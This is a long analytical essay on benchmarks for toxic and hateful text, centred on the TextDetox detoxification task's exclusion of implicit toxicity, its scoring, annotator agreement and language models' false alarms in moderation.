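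| Language | Candidate sentences | Share detoxified |
|---|---|---|
| German | 3,521 | 31% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 33% |
| Russian | 30,000 | 35% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 43% |
| Spanish | 720 | 46% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 56% |
| Chinese | 1,380 | 72% |
| Ukrainian | 2,700 | 80% |

These shares overstate how much toxic text the rule excluded, because some rejected sentences were not toxic. Amharic annotators, for example, could reject a tweet as hate speech, as normal speech, or because they could not decide. The procedures also differed between languages, so small differences in the table mean little.

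The large differences seem to result from where the candidates came from. The Ukrainian team searched tweets for words on a list of obscenities, and four fifths of what they found was suitable. Some of the Spanish candidates came from a hate speech dataset, which Dementieva and colleagues give as the reason for the higher rejection rate. German candidates also included posts that two experts had classified as hate speech. The Chinese team had already screened its comments, keeping those with one to five toxic words that made up less than half of the text. Sentences found by searching for rude words mostly fit the benchmark, unlike those found by searching for hostility.

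In 2025 the organisers used software for more of the screening. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov et al., 2025) describes how each of the six new test sets was built. For French, the team began with 12,601 Reddit sentences that Perspective had scored at 50 or more out of 100. They used Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to judge whether each one could be detoxified, and kept the 9,103 that passed. This filter removed about half of the sentences scoring at least 75, but only 22 percent of those between 50 and 75.

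The overview calls the first group "highly toxic", although Perspective scores do not measure severity. The sentences that Perspective classified as toxic with the highest confidence were still more than twice as likely to be dropped. The French test set therefore has fewer of the clearest cases than its source, the opposite of what one would expect from a benchmark whose stated scope is explicit toxicity.

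Two of the Italian team's sources were collections of about 5,000 tweets each, one on misogyny and the other on hostility to gay and transgender people. The team scored the tweets with Perspective and excluded those that were "either insufficiently toxic or excessively severe", which left 200 from each collection. Dementieva and colleagues acknowledge in the overview that content can be hateful without being toxic in Perspective's sense. Politely worded misogyny would probably have scored too low to be included.

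For Hebrew, a language model classified comments from an Israeli news forum as explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive or inoffensive, using instructions that mentioned devices such as irony and metaphor. The team therefore had a set of comments that the model had labeled implicitly offensive, but they kept only the explicitly offensive comments and discarded anything borderline or ambiguous.

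The Japanese figures are the most lopsided. A graduate student reviewed 3,488 sentences that a keyword search had picked out of an anonymous discussion forum, and could detoxify 600 of them. Some of the rest were not toxic, but most were unusable because the whole text was toxic. These sentences contained listed offensive words but no other content worth keeping.

Hinglish is a partial exception because its data came from Facebook posts that earlier researchers had labelled either overtly or covertly aggressive, and covert aggression is close to what other researchers call implicit toxicity. But a researcher then selected only posts that had toxic content and could be detoxified, stopping at 600. The overview doesn't give the number of covertly aggressive posts among them.

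The 9,000 test sentences are thus a poor sample of toxic speech, and not a good one of openly toxic speech either. The results can be read as a measure of how well systems clean up rude language, but a high score is not evidence that a system can deal with toxic posts in general. On a German forum like the ones the organisers drew on, perhaps most toxic posts would be of a kind the benchmark doesn't test.

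### The joint score

TextDetox ranks systems by a joint score, J, which combines three measurements of each rewrite. In the 2025 edition it is

J = (1/n) × Σ (STA × SIM × FL)

where n is the number of test sentences and the sum runs over all of them. Each factor lies between 0 and 1.

STA (style transfer accuracy) measures how non-toxic the rewrite is. (The 2025 overview uses TOX in the formula but STA in the results tables.) A classifier estimates how likely the rewrite is to be toxic, and a lower probability gives a higher score. The score is 0 if the rewrite is more toxic than the original and 1 if it is less toxic than a human reference rewrite.

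SIM is similarity of content. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. In 2024 the organisers compared the rewrite only with the original, but in 2025 they also compared it with the human reference. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, the description of one of the leading entries, give the weights as 0.4 for the original and 0.6 for the reference. FL is fluency, for which the organisers used a model that was originally designed to judge translations. (Dang and D'Elia also print a formula for STA, but its inequality points the wrong way: it would give a bonus to rewrites that are more toxic than the reference, although their text describes a penalty.)

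Multiplying the scores makes it hard for a system to do well by sacrificing one quality for another. A system that replaces every input with "Have a nice day" would be fluent and harmless, but its low similarity would pull down the product. This works well for the printer complaint, because a good rewrite removes the obscenity while still saying that the printer is jammed.

This scoring works less well when the message itself is toxic. In an invented example with invented scores, someone who wants to expel a group of families writes "We should help those families return home". One system returns the sentence unchanged. It contains no offensive words, so the classifier gives it 0.95 for non-toxicity. The annotator had nothing rude to remove, so the human reference is also the unchanged sentence, and the output gets 1.0 for similarity. Another system returns "We should help those families settle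 in", which gets only 0.5 for similarity because it removes the hostile message. Both outputs get 0.9 for fluency.

| Output | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism left unchanged | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Hostile message removed | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.441 |

The adjustments against the reference could raise these products to 0.90 and 0.45 at most, so the order would stay the same. The exact similarity value of 0.5 also matters little. Real software might well give the two sentences a higher score, since they share most of their words. But the rewrite would need a similarity of about 0.97 to outscore the unchanged euphemism, and even the human references averaged only 0.93 in the 2025 English results.

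The result would be different if the annotator had written "We should help those families settle in" as the reference. The unchanged euphemism would match the original perfectly and the reference only half as well, for a similarity of 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The system that produced the annotator's sentence would have a similarity of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8. With the other numbers as before, the unchanged euphemism would score 0.60 and the rewrite 0.71. The 2025 formula can therefore favour removing a hostile message, provided that the human reference also removes it. Under the TextDetox guidelines, annotators would not write such a reference, because they must preserve the content and skip the sentence if they cannot. In 2024, SIM ignored the reference, so the unchanged sentence would always have had a perfect similarity.

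Even in rude sentences, the insult can be hard to separate from the content. For the 2025 edition, the organisers also tested language models as judges and wrote instructions with examples for them. In these examples, "Why do you behave like an asshole?" counts as having the same meaning as "Why do you act so bad?", but a sentence calling a political party a gang of idiots does not count as having the same meaning as "They just dont know their stuff". Here the organisers seem to treat the contempt, or perhaps the mention of the party, as part of the meaning.

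### How far deleting words gets

If a benchmark consists of sentences with removable offensive words, the obvious method is to delete those words. The organisers included this method as a baseline for teams to beat, and it deletes every word on a list of toxic vocabulary. The table compares it with human rewrites and with each year's best competing system. The 2024 scores come from human judges, and the 2025 scores are automatic averages for the nine languages with training data.

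| Output | 2024, human judges | 2025, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.85 | 0.854 |
| Best system | 0.77 | 0.685 (GemDetox) |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.56 | 0.536 |
| Unchanged copy of the input | not judged | 0.475 |

Deletion seems to do respectably for such a crude method. In 2024 it scored slightly above the 0.54 of a language model that the organisers had trained on the task's own data. But the baseline for these scores is high, since in 2025 a system could get 0.475 by leaving the text unchanged.

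The 2024 judging has a similar floor. Dementieva and colleagues had crowd workers judge rewrites of 100 sentences per language. A rewrite got 1 for toxicity if the original was more toxic, 0 if the rewrite was more toxic, and 0.5 if the workers saw no difference. It got 1 for content if the meaning was similar, and 1 for fluency if it was at least as fluent as the original. An unchanged copy should therefore score about 0.5 (0.5 × 1 × 1). Deletion scored 0.56, not far above that, and only 0.47 in English, so the judges apparently thought it did about as much harm as good.

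Deletion falls short partly because the lists are incomplete. They range from 133 entries for Hindi to about 141,000 for Russian, where a single obscenity can have many forms. The Japanese list has 328 entries. In 2025, deletion scored 0.441 in Japanese, compared with 0.440 for leaving the text unchanged, so it can have deleted very little.

Deleting rude words can also damage a sentence's grammar. In English, deleting listed words raised non-toxicity from 0.53 to 0.83, which suggests that much of the toxicity the classifier detects in these sentences comes from their vocabulary. But it also lowered fluency from 0.74 to 0.66. The better systems can find a substitute where deletion would make the sentence ungrammatical, as in the "bad excuse" example. Their advantage on this benchmark comes largely from detecting more rude words and writing better sentences, neither of which requires them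 to recognise hostility in polite sentences.

Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, marked every word in the input that was on the toxic word list and told a language model to pay special attention to the marked words. If a classifier still rated the output as toxic, the system sent it back for another attempt. The team credits the marking with helping the system to detect "subtle or implicit toxicity", but a list of toxic words is unlikely to help find toxicity that contains no such words, and the test set was not designed to include implicit toxicity. The system scored 0.612, while the organisers' baseline, which used the same model without the list, scored 0.675.

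### GemDetox and its footnote

Dang and D'Elia at the University of Copenhagen developed GemDetox, which came first in the 2025 automatic ranking. They started from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and trained it further on the organisers' 3,600 sentence pairs, machine translations of those pairs, and pairs the model had generated itself. They used a detector based on the deletion baseline's word lists to pick out slurs and profanity, then prompted the model to identify the toxic elements, work out what the sentence meant, rewrite it in neutral words and check the result.

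GemDetox won narrowly, scoring 0.6852 to the runner-up's 0.6850. For each input it produced three rewrites, and Dang and D'Elia chose the one with the highest joint score against a human reference. A moderation platform would have no such reference for a new post, so the system would probably do somewhat worse there.

Dang and D'Elia also read 150 of their system's rewrites in each language. In some French and Italian examples, the system had replaced an obscene insult with the equivalent of "idiots", which is milder but still demeans the same people.

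The definition of toxicity caused the most trouble in Hebrew. Dang and D'Elia found that the Hebrew test set mixed explicit insults, political disapproval and partisan hate, and that models often removed non-toxic political criticism or left implicit hostility in place. They do not count these errors, so it is unclear how common the errors were. The organisers had tried to remove everything implicit from this test set, evidently without success. A forum comment can contain both a crude insult and a veiled attack, so selecting it for the insult also brings in the veiled attack. A system that removes only the insult still does what the task asks.

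The organisers' results also suggest that the neutral content was hard to identify in Hebrew. Their AI judge gave the human reference rewrites an average of 0.58 for preserving the meaning, compared with at least 0.84 in every other language. GemDetox's Hebrew rewrites got 0.91. This is weak evidence, because the organisers had trained the judge on other languages and ran it on only 100 Hebrew sentences. Still, the low score for the human rewrites is what one would expect if the annotators often had to change the message to make it acceptable.

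Near the start of their paper, Dang and D'Elia say the competition excludes sarcasm, coded hate speech and passive-aggressive formulations. PAN's list is the same except that it has "direct hate to some group" instead of coded hate speech. The change makes the restriction sound more natural than it is. Readers could easily think that the benchmark covers all openly hateful text and excludes only hidden toxicity.

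They defend the restriction in a footnote, which says that subtle toxicity is "just as dangerous as a social phenomenon" because euphemisms and ordinary terms can bring dehumanising ideas into everyday speech and gradually make hatred seem normal. They cite a 2019 article by the sociologist Celine-Marie Pascale in support. But they argue that researchers have to divide a problem into "smaller and more manageable steps", and call explicit toxicity their starting point.

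The footnote is unusually frank, since most entrants could have accepted the organisers' rule without comment. The concession about danger makes the defence depend on the claim that this work is a first step, which is open to doubt. A first step should make the next one easier. Better multilingual models and training data might well do that, but the task itself may not, because it requires neutral content to preserve, and the organisers excluded implicit toxicity because it often has none. If Dementieva and colleagues are right that such toxicity needs a new definition of the task, a team could reach a perfect joint score on all 9,000 sentences and still not know how to handle "We should help those families return home".

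## Reasons for limiting scope to explicit toxicity

Dang and D'Elia argue for proceeding in manageable steps, which is one of five arguments for keeping implicit toxicity out of a benchmark. The others concern what a rewrite can achieve, how well annotators agree, how much they can learn from a single sentence, and how broader moderation affects satire and political opinion. Each argument has some merit, but none justifies an exclusion as broad as TextDetox's, and two also apply to offensive words.

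### Some messages have no acceptable rewrite

The TextDetox organisers limit their scope to explicit toxicity mainly for reasons of feasibility. They argue that a detoxification system must preserve a text's meaning, and that in some texts the meaning itself is toxic.

This argument seems sound for rewriting. Relaxing the first premise would let systems change the message, but a tool that changes "We should help those families return home" to "We should help those families settle in" attributes to the writer an opinion they do not hold.

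Much of moderation doesn't involve rewriting, though. A detector only has to decide whether a post is hostile, and a system that ranks posts for human review only has to put the likely cases near the top. Neither task requires the post to contain neutral content that a rewrite could preserve. Annotators who skip a sentence because nothing acceptable would remain have already judged it hostile. If they recorded their reason, even a detoxification benchmark could keep the sentence and reward systems for declining to rewrite it.

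Ranking can be useful even where classification fails. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent were hateful. No classifier they tried had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, reached high recall only with very low precision. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent that the best classifiers scored highest. A reviewer reading those top-scoring tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 among tweets picked at random. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that this kind of review could prevent 80 percent of users' exposure to English-language hate for about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue.

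The study's labels do not distinguish explicit from implicit hate, so the half that ranked lower may contain most of the implicit cases. This makes the study weak evidence that current rankings would bring implicit hate to a reviewer's attention, though it is still good evidence that a system can help moderators without classifying posts reliably, let alone rewriting them.

### Annotators agree less about implicit cases

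A benchmark needs labels that other careful people would also give. If annotators disagree about implicit toxicity, a system's score on such texts depends partly on whose labels it matches. The argument for leaving these texts out holds only if annotators agree less on implicit cases than on explicit ones and exclusion is the right response to low agreement.

The evidence for lower agreement is fairly indirect. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) introduced the AbuseEval dataset, which relabels tweets from OffensEval, a 2019 competition on offensive language, as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive. Three members of the research team labelled the same 100 tweets and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. All three agreed on 63 tweets, but two of them agreed on 88, so much of the disagreement came from the third. After they discussed their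 differences and relabelled the same tweets, kappa rose to 0.86. This shows that they could settle their disagreements about those tweets, but not how well they would agree on new ones.

In *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) built the ISHate dataset from seven existing ones and labelled 11,247 hateful messages as explicit or implicit. In a pilot, annotators trained in linguistics agreed on this distinction with a kappa of 0.79. However, a trained annotator needed about 30 seconds for an explicit message and well over a minute for an implicit or subtle one, which is a practical reason for a small team to leave implicit messages out.

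More recent figures are lower. In *ParsHate*, kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit. In *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025), five annotators went through all 798 tweets that AbuseEval labels implicitly abusive and decided whether each one abused an identity group, abused somebody else or was not abusive. Their kappa was 0.54.

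| Dataset | What annotators decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Explicitly, implicitly or not abusive | 0.61, then 0.86 after discussion |
| ISHate | Whether hate is explicit or implicit | 0.79 |
| ParsHate | Whether a tweet is hateful | 0.69 |
| ParsHate | Whether hate is explicit or implicit | 0.51 |
| Parent and colleagues | Whom an implicitly abusive tweet abuses, if anyone | 0.54 |

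A benchmark maker wants to know whether people agree that an implicit text is toxic, but most of these figures measure something else. The ISHate figure measures agreement on how a hateful text expresses its hate. The Persian annotators had far more trouble agreeing on this, so the guideline, the language and the annotators' training evidently make a large difference.

The results from Parent and colleagues are also less discouraging than their kappa suggests. Majority vote classed 395 of the tweets as abuse of an identity group, 393 as abuse of someone else and only 10 as not abusive. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about the target rather than about whether there was any abuse. However, people may be quicker to see abuse in a collection of tweets that others have already labelled abusive.

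A second task in ParsHate provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. Annotators marked the words that conveyed the hate, with a kappa of 0.64 for explicit hate and 0.44 for implicit hate. This supports the first premise, although locating an insinuation in a sentence is probably harder than noticing it.

Agreement is also often low when annotators aren't asked about implicit hate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.28 for the Gab Hate Corpus, a widely used set of posts from the social network Gab. Its annotators were unanimous on 75 percent of the posts, but fewer than a tenth of the posts are hateful, so much of that agreement could be chance. The paper's comparison also includes values from 0.36 for Somali to 0.71 for Yorùbá in hate speech datasets for African languages. If a kappa between 0.5 and 0.6 were a reason to exclude implicit toxicity, it would also be a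 reason to exclude several established benchmarks.

### How annotators' beliefs affect their labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that disagreement among annotators is partly systematic, so collecting more labels would not average all of it out. They ran two studies with participants from the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English and five were anti-Black. Participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted offensive speech, and traditionalism.

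The five anti-Black posts, one of which read "Where is white history month?", contained no swear words or slurs, so a benchmark based on offensive words would exclude all of them. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and the less racist (−0.57) they found these posts. Racism ratings were higher among participants who thought hate speech harmful (0.53) and lower among those who valued the freedom to offend (−0.47).

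Beliefs also affected ratings of the posts with swear words, but less strongly. The highest correlation was 0.25, between traditionalism and finding the posts offensive. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measurements have in common, so racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, while traditionalism accounts for about 6 percent for the posts with swear words. These figures are rough because there were only five posts of each kind, but they fit the claim that labels depend more on the annotator when a text has no offensive words.

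The second study was closer to ordinary dataset construction. Six people from a pool of 173 annotators rated each of 571 posts, and the anti-Black posts could now contain slurs. The associations with racist beliefs were in the same direction as in the first study. Conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings of anti-Black posts with Perspective's scores. The scores correlated somewhat better with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17), though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

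These results support the first premise of the argument but undermine the second. People who hold a prejudice are less likely to object when others express it, so their disagreement with other annotators is weak evidence that a post is harmless. Even so, the anti-Black posts received high average offensiveness ratings, 3.85 out of 5 from Black participants and 3.59 from white participants. If a benchmark maker drops every text on which annotators with different beliefs disagree, only the texts that even prejudiced annotators consider toxic will remain.

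The alternative is to treat disagreement among annotators as data. Sap and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' attitudes and modelling the variation in their labels, and *Beyond Majority Voting* models groups of like-minded annotators instead of taking a single vote. This does not make the labels more reliable in the ordinary sense. A small difference between two systems on implicit texts will still mean little, and users of the benchmark will have to decide whose judgement should count. A majority vote also involves that decision, because the result depends on which annotators the researchers recruited.

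### One sentence may not show what the writer meant

Annotators sometimes disagree because the text alone does not show whether it is toxic. For example, "Brilliant work, as ever" is an insult only if the work was bad. If a benchmark presents the sentence without that context, its label is a guess, and a system that labels it differently has not made a meaningful error.

Parent and colleagues found that many of their most disputed tweets were of this kind. One tweet, which was addressed to another user and included a link, reads "Great Gun Control! Takes Concentration and Steady Hand!" and then congratulates a woman. It could be sincere praise for someone's shooting or a sarcastic comment on a news story, and the five annotators used all three available labels for it. In ISHate, Ocampo and colleagues marked 49 percent of the implicit messages as lacking context.

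Caselli and colleagues had annotators label a tweet not abusive if they could not interpret it without knowing more about the situation. One of their examples is a tweet that tells another user "I miss you" and adds a sexist insult. The tweet might be a threat or an ordinary message between friends. The insult would make it explicit under a test of vocabulary, yet its meaning depends on context as much as that of any sarcastic remark. Restricting a benchmark to text with offensive words does not remove this kind of ambiguity.

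Several teams have asked people to judge comments with and without the preceding conversation to measure how often context changes a label. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), the label changed for 13 of 250 Wikipedia comments, or about 5 percent. Nine became toxic and four became non-toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) made the same comparison for 10,000 posts. Most labels stayed the same, and when they changed, context usually made the post seem less toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) likewise reports that context mainly corrected labels from toxic to non-toxic.

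Context seldom changes whether an ordinary comment is judged toxic, and when it does, it more often makes the comment seem harmless. Averages across all comments probably understate the importance of context for implicit toxicity, because most sampled comments are harmless in any context. A five percent change overall could include a much larger change among sarcastic remarks.

Still, the argument justifies excluding only sentences that are ambiguous without context, and a sentence can be implicit without being ambiguous. To understand "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", readers need some knowledge of prejudice but hardly any of the conversation, and they need neither to understand the sentence about non-white immigration. A benchmark maker could include sentences like these, show annotators the previous message where there is one, and leave out whatever they still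 cannot interpret. This would take more work than searching for offensive words, and the previous message would not always be enough, since the missing information may be in a television programme or a private joke.

### Legitimate speech at risk

Satire about prejudice, criticism of a religion and an argument for lower immigration can all resemble implicit hate. If moderators look for hostile implications, they will sometimes find them where there are none and remove posts that broke no rule. The argument for a narrow scope is that anyone can see an offensive word, but an implication has to be interpreted, and a government or a company can stretch the interpretation to cover opinions it dislikes.

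International human rights standards reflect a similar caution. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in 2012 after a series of United Nations workshops, lists six factors for deciding whether speech amounts to criminal incitement to hatred: the context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, how widely it spread, and how likely it was to cause harm. A classifier given a post in isolation can assess only its content and form. Platforms can and do remove legal speech, so the Rabat test does not bind them, but they need much of the same information to distinguish satire from bigotry.

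There is good evidence that language models sometimes mistake harmless text for hate. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo on three datasets of implicit hate, including Latent Hatred, with five wordings of the question. A system's recall is higher than its precision exactly when it wrongly flags more harmless texts than it misses hateful ones. On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points with every wording. LLaMA-2 leaned the same way with most wordings, but was fairly balanced when it also had to explain its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to balanced, leaning slightly towards missing hate.

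Zhang and colleagues blame the models' over-sensitivity on the combination of a sensitive group with a sensitive topic. For example, the models wrongly flagged a plain news report that vandals had targeted the home of Black women. On the third dataset, ToxiGen, the harmless examples lacked this combination, and the models were not over-sensitive in the same way.

Later tests show that the problem persists, though not in every model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models on the same 200 ToxiGen statements, half toxic and half harmless.

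| Model | Harmless statements flagged | Toxic statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% |

Llama flagged nearly everything, including a remark that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing. OLMo flagged hardly anything and passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The exact percentages depend on how the question is worded. On another of Hu's benchmarks, Llama's false alarm rate fell from 97 to 33 percent when Hu swapped the letters of the two possible answers. Llama and OLMo are also small models by current standards. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, flagged 10 percent of harmless items and missed 19 percent of harmful ones across Hu's seven benchmarks.

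A more recent model can still over-flag comments that address someone as "you". Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already labelled. Among comments the crowd labelled non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without "you" or a similar form of address, but 51 percent of those with four or more such words. The corresponding figures for a single crowd worker were 6 and 10 percent. Haiku classified a reply containing "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Showing it the comment being replied to did not fix the problem. Yue studied toxicity in general rather than implicit hate, but a model that mistakes a friendly "you" for hostility would be a poor judge of political argument.

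The danger to legitimate speech is therefore real, but it is less clear whether a narrow scope reduces it. Offensive words also cause false alarms, apparently at a higher rate. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven language models on harmless comments, and all of them wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments without such terms, because those comments were far more numerous. Tonneau and colleagues found that the main reason for low precision on Twitter was profane or aggressive language that did not attack a protected group.

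Older tools have the same weakness. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others. One sample that detectors misjudged began "Gay people are awesome". Perspective flagged praise even though it was trained mostly on explicit examples.

Some systems miss much of the implicit hate they are tested on. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that ordinary prompting methods caught only 42 to 59 percent of it on average. A policy based on the fear of over-removal would address the wrong problem for such systems, or for OLMo.

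More importantly, a benchmark and a moderation policy can differ in scope. A platform's software will have to process satire and political argument whether or not a benchmark contains any. If researchers leave out both implicit hate and the harmless texts that resemble it, people who rely on the benchmark can't learn from it how often a system confuses the two. Concern for free expression is therefore a reason to include difficult harmless texts and to report false alarms separately, as Hu does. Platforms are better placed to address concerns about what happens to flagged posts, since they can send doubtful cases to a person or write clearer rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), every model flagged fewer randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky when given detailed rules instead of only category names.

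### Solving the easy part first

Researchers often make progress by simplifying, so it is reasonable to start with slurs and insults. But for explicit toxicity to be a useful first step, at least three things would have to be true. The skills systems need to detect it would have to help with implicit toxicity too. The first benchmark would have to leave implicitly toxic texts unlabelled, since a system that learns to classify them as harmless will later have to unlearn this. And somebody would have to build a second benchmark for implicit toxicity, even though researchers can keep publishing results on the first.

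A team could in principle have won the OffensEval competition with a good enough word list and no method for recognising implied insults. Caselli and colleagues calculated how well a perfect list of profanities and slurs would do on the test set, which had 240 offensive tweets. The list would find the 154 that contained such a word and miss the other 86. With no false alarms, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.64, for an F1 of 0.78. The winning system, which used the language model BERT, had an F1 of 0.75 on the offensive tweets.

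Systems that detect explicit hate well can still do badly on implicit hate, even when they are trained on both. The language model DeBERTa, for example, scored an F1 of 0.85 on the explicit messages in ISHate and 0.44 on the implicit ones. Its training data had about eight explicit examples for every implicit one, so scarcity may explain part of the gap. Ocampo and colleagues then added nearly 24,000 artificial implicit examples, most of them altered versions of existing messages. Training on these examples raised the F1 of a related model, HateBERT, from 0.41 to 0.53 on implicit hate and left it at 0.83 on explicit hate.

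One experiment by Caselli and colleagues suggests that labels that include implicit abuse can even improve the detection of explicit hate. They trained BERT on the same tweets twice, once with OffensEval's original labels and once with their own, which depended less on offensive vocabulary. They then tested both versions on HatEval, a separate hate speech benchmark. The F1, averaged over hateful and harmless tweets, was 0.53 with the original labels and 0.59 with the new ones. In a sample that the team checked, up to 98 percent of HatEval's hateful messages were explicit, so the new labels helped with the kind of hate that should have been easier to detect. The gain may have come from no longer treating harmless swearing as abuse, and not from the implicit examples.

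None of these experiments tests the argument directly. A direct test would compare how well two similar systems detect implicit toxicity, one trained on explicit toxicity alone and the other without this training. If the first did clearly better, that would be a good argument for working in stages.

The case has also weakened as general-purpose language models have improved. When researchers had to train a classifier from scratch, it made sense to begin with examples that were cheap to collect and label. Hu did not train the models for the test and gave them only a question and two possible answers. Qwen2.5-32B still recognised 95 percent of the toxic ToxiGen statements, though it also flagged 19 percent of the harmless ones. Hu left out statements that human raters had given the middle toxicity score, so the test contains few borderline cases. But the results show that researchers can already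 measure how systems handle much implicit toxicity, without first finishing their work on explicit toxicity.

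## What a boundary based on offensive words misses and wrongly flags

The simplest way to restrict a benchmark to explicit toxicity is to require an offensive word in every toxic text, but this leaves out abuse expressed without such words. To estimate how much, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, checked every abusive post in eight English datasets against a lexicon of abusive words. The share of abusive posts containing at least one of these words ranged from 32.7 percent, in a 2018 dataset of aggressive posts, to 76.7 percent, in the data for a Google competition on toxic comments. In OffensEval it was 54 percent.

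These figures are somewhat too low, because no lexicon is complete. Wiegand and his co-authors read 500 of the remaining posts from each of the five datasets with the most implicit abuse, and on average 14.5 percent contained an abusive word that the lexicon lacked. In OffensEval it was 34.4 percent, which would raise that dataset's explicit share to about 70 percent, close to the 64 percent that Caselli and colleagues counted in its test set. Even with this correction, fewer than half of the abusive posts in three of the five datasets contained an offensive word.

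Most of the implicit abuse that fit a category was not very subtle. Sarcasm, which the TextDetox organisers give as an example of what they exclude, made up only 0.4 percent of the posts, and euphemisms 1.8 percent. Posts that presented a group as criminals made up 15 percent, other stereotypes 12.4 percent and jokes 8.7 percent. A claim that members of some religion rob old people contains no slur, but its meaning is obvious. About a quarter of the posts fit no category. Some of these were as short as "RIP", and many made sense only with a missing image or link.

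### How keyword sampling rewards learning words

The share of abuse that is explicit varies so much partly because researchers collected the posts in different ways. In large random samples, most of the abuse that annotators find is explicit. Wiegand and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether this is because most online abuse is explicit or because annotators notice it more easily when it is. Researchers who search for topics or keywords that attract abuse tend to find more implicit abuse, unless the keywords are themselves offensive.

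Either kind of search can make a dataset too easy to classify. If researchers search for sexist comments about sport, the words "women" and "football" may appear only in the dataset's abusive posts. A classifier can then score well by flagging every post that contains those words, even when it cannot recognise what makes the post abusive.

SBFrames, one of the eight datasets, shows how strong such clues can be. It combines older datasets with posts from a white supremacist forum and from Reddit pages for offensive jokes. As a result, 93.8 percent of the posts that mention Jews are abusive, as are 87.8 percent of those that mention Muslims and 67.3 percent of those that mention women. A program that flagged every mention of Jews would usually be right on this dataset without any notion of antisemitism, but on an ordinary forum it would also flag harmless posts such as holiday greetings.

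Most of the jokes consist of a question and a short answer. More than 80 percent of the posts with this pattern are abusive, so a classifier can also learn to detect the pattern instead of the joke's meaning. In earlier work by Wiegand's group, classifiers trained on datasets with a lot of implicit abuse did badly on other datasets, even at finding explicit abuse, which suggests that classifiers do rely on such shortcuts.

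To test whether systems understand implicit abuse, a benchmark needs both implicitly abusive posts and harmless posts that mention the same groups and topics. Otherwise, a system can get a high score from vocabulary alone.

### Recall on explicit posts and on all posts

In the invented forum described earlier, 60 of the 100 hostile posts were explicit and 40 implicit, and the system caught none of the implicit ones. Even a system that catches 12 of them does much worse than readers would expect from its benchmark score.

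| Posts | Number | Caught by the system | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Implicit | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All hostile posts | 100 | 69 | 69% |

A benchmark of explicit toxicity would report a recall of 95 percent, although the system catches only 69 percent of all hostile posts.

The size of the gap depends on the mix of posts. If e is the explicit share of hostile posts, then

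overall recall = e × (recall on explicit posts) + (1 − e) × (recall on implicit posts)

The same system would have an overall recall of about 80 percent with the highest explicit share that Wiegand and colleagues found (76.7 percent) and about 51 percent with the lowest (32.7 percent). Its benchmark score would be 95 percent in both cases.

The benchmark could also lead a platform to choose the wrong system. Suppose a competing system catches 54 of the explicit posts and 30 of the implicit ones. It scores lower on the benchmark, at 90 percent, but catches 84 of the 100 hostile posts.

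### HateCheck and ToxiGen

Researchers have to test explicit and implicit hostility separately to measure this gap in real systems. Röttger and colleagues made this easier in 2021 with HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases. They cover 29 kinds of test, such as threats, slurs, misspelt insults, implied insults, and quotations of hate speech by people who object to it. The team created many of the cases by inserting the names of seven groups into templates, so researchers can compare how a system treats the same sentence about different people.

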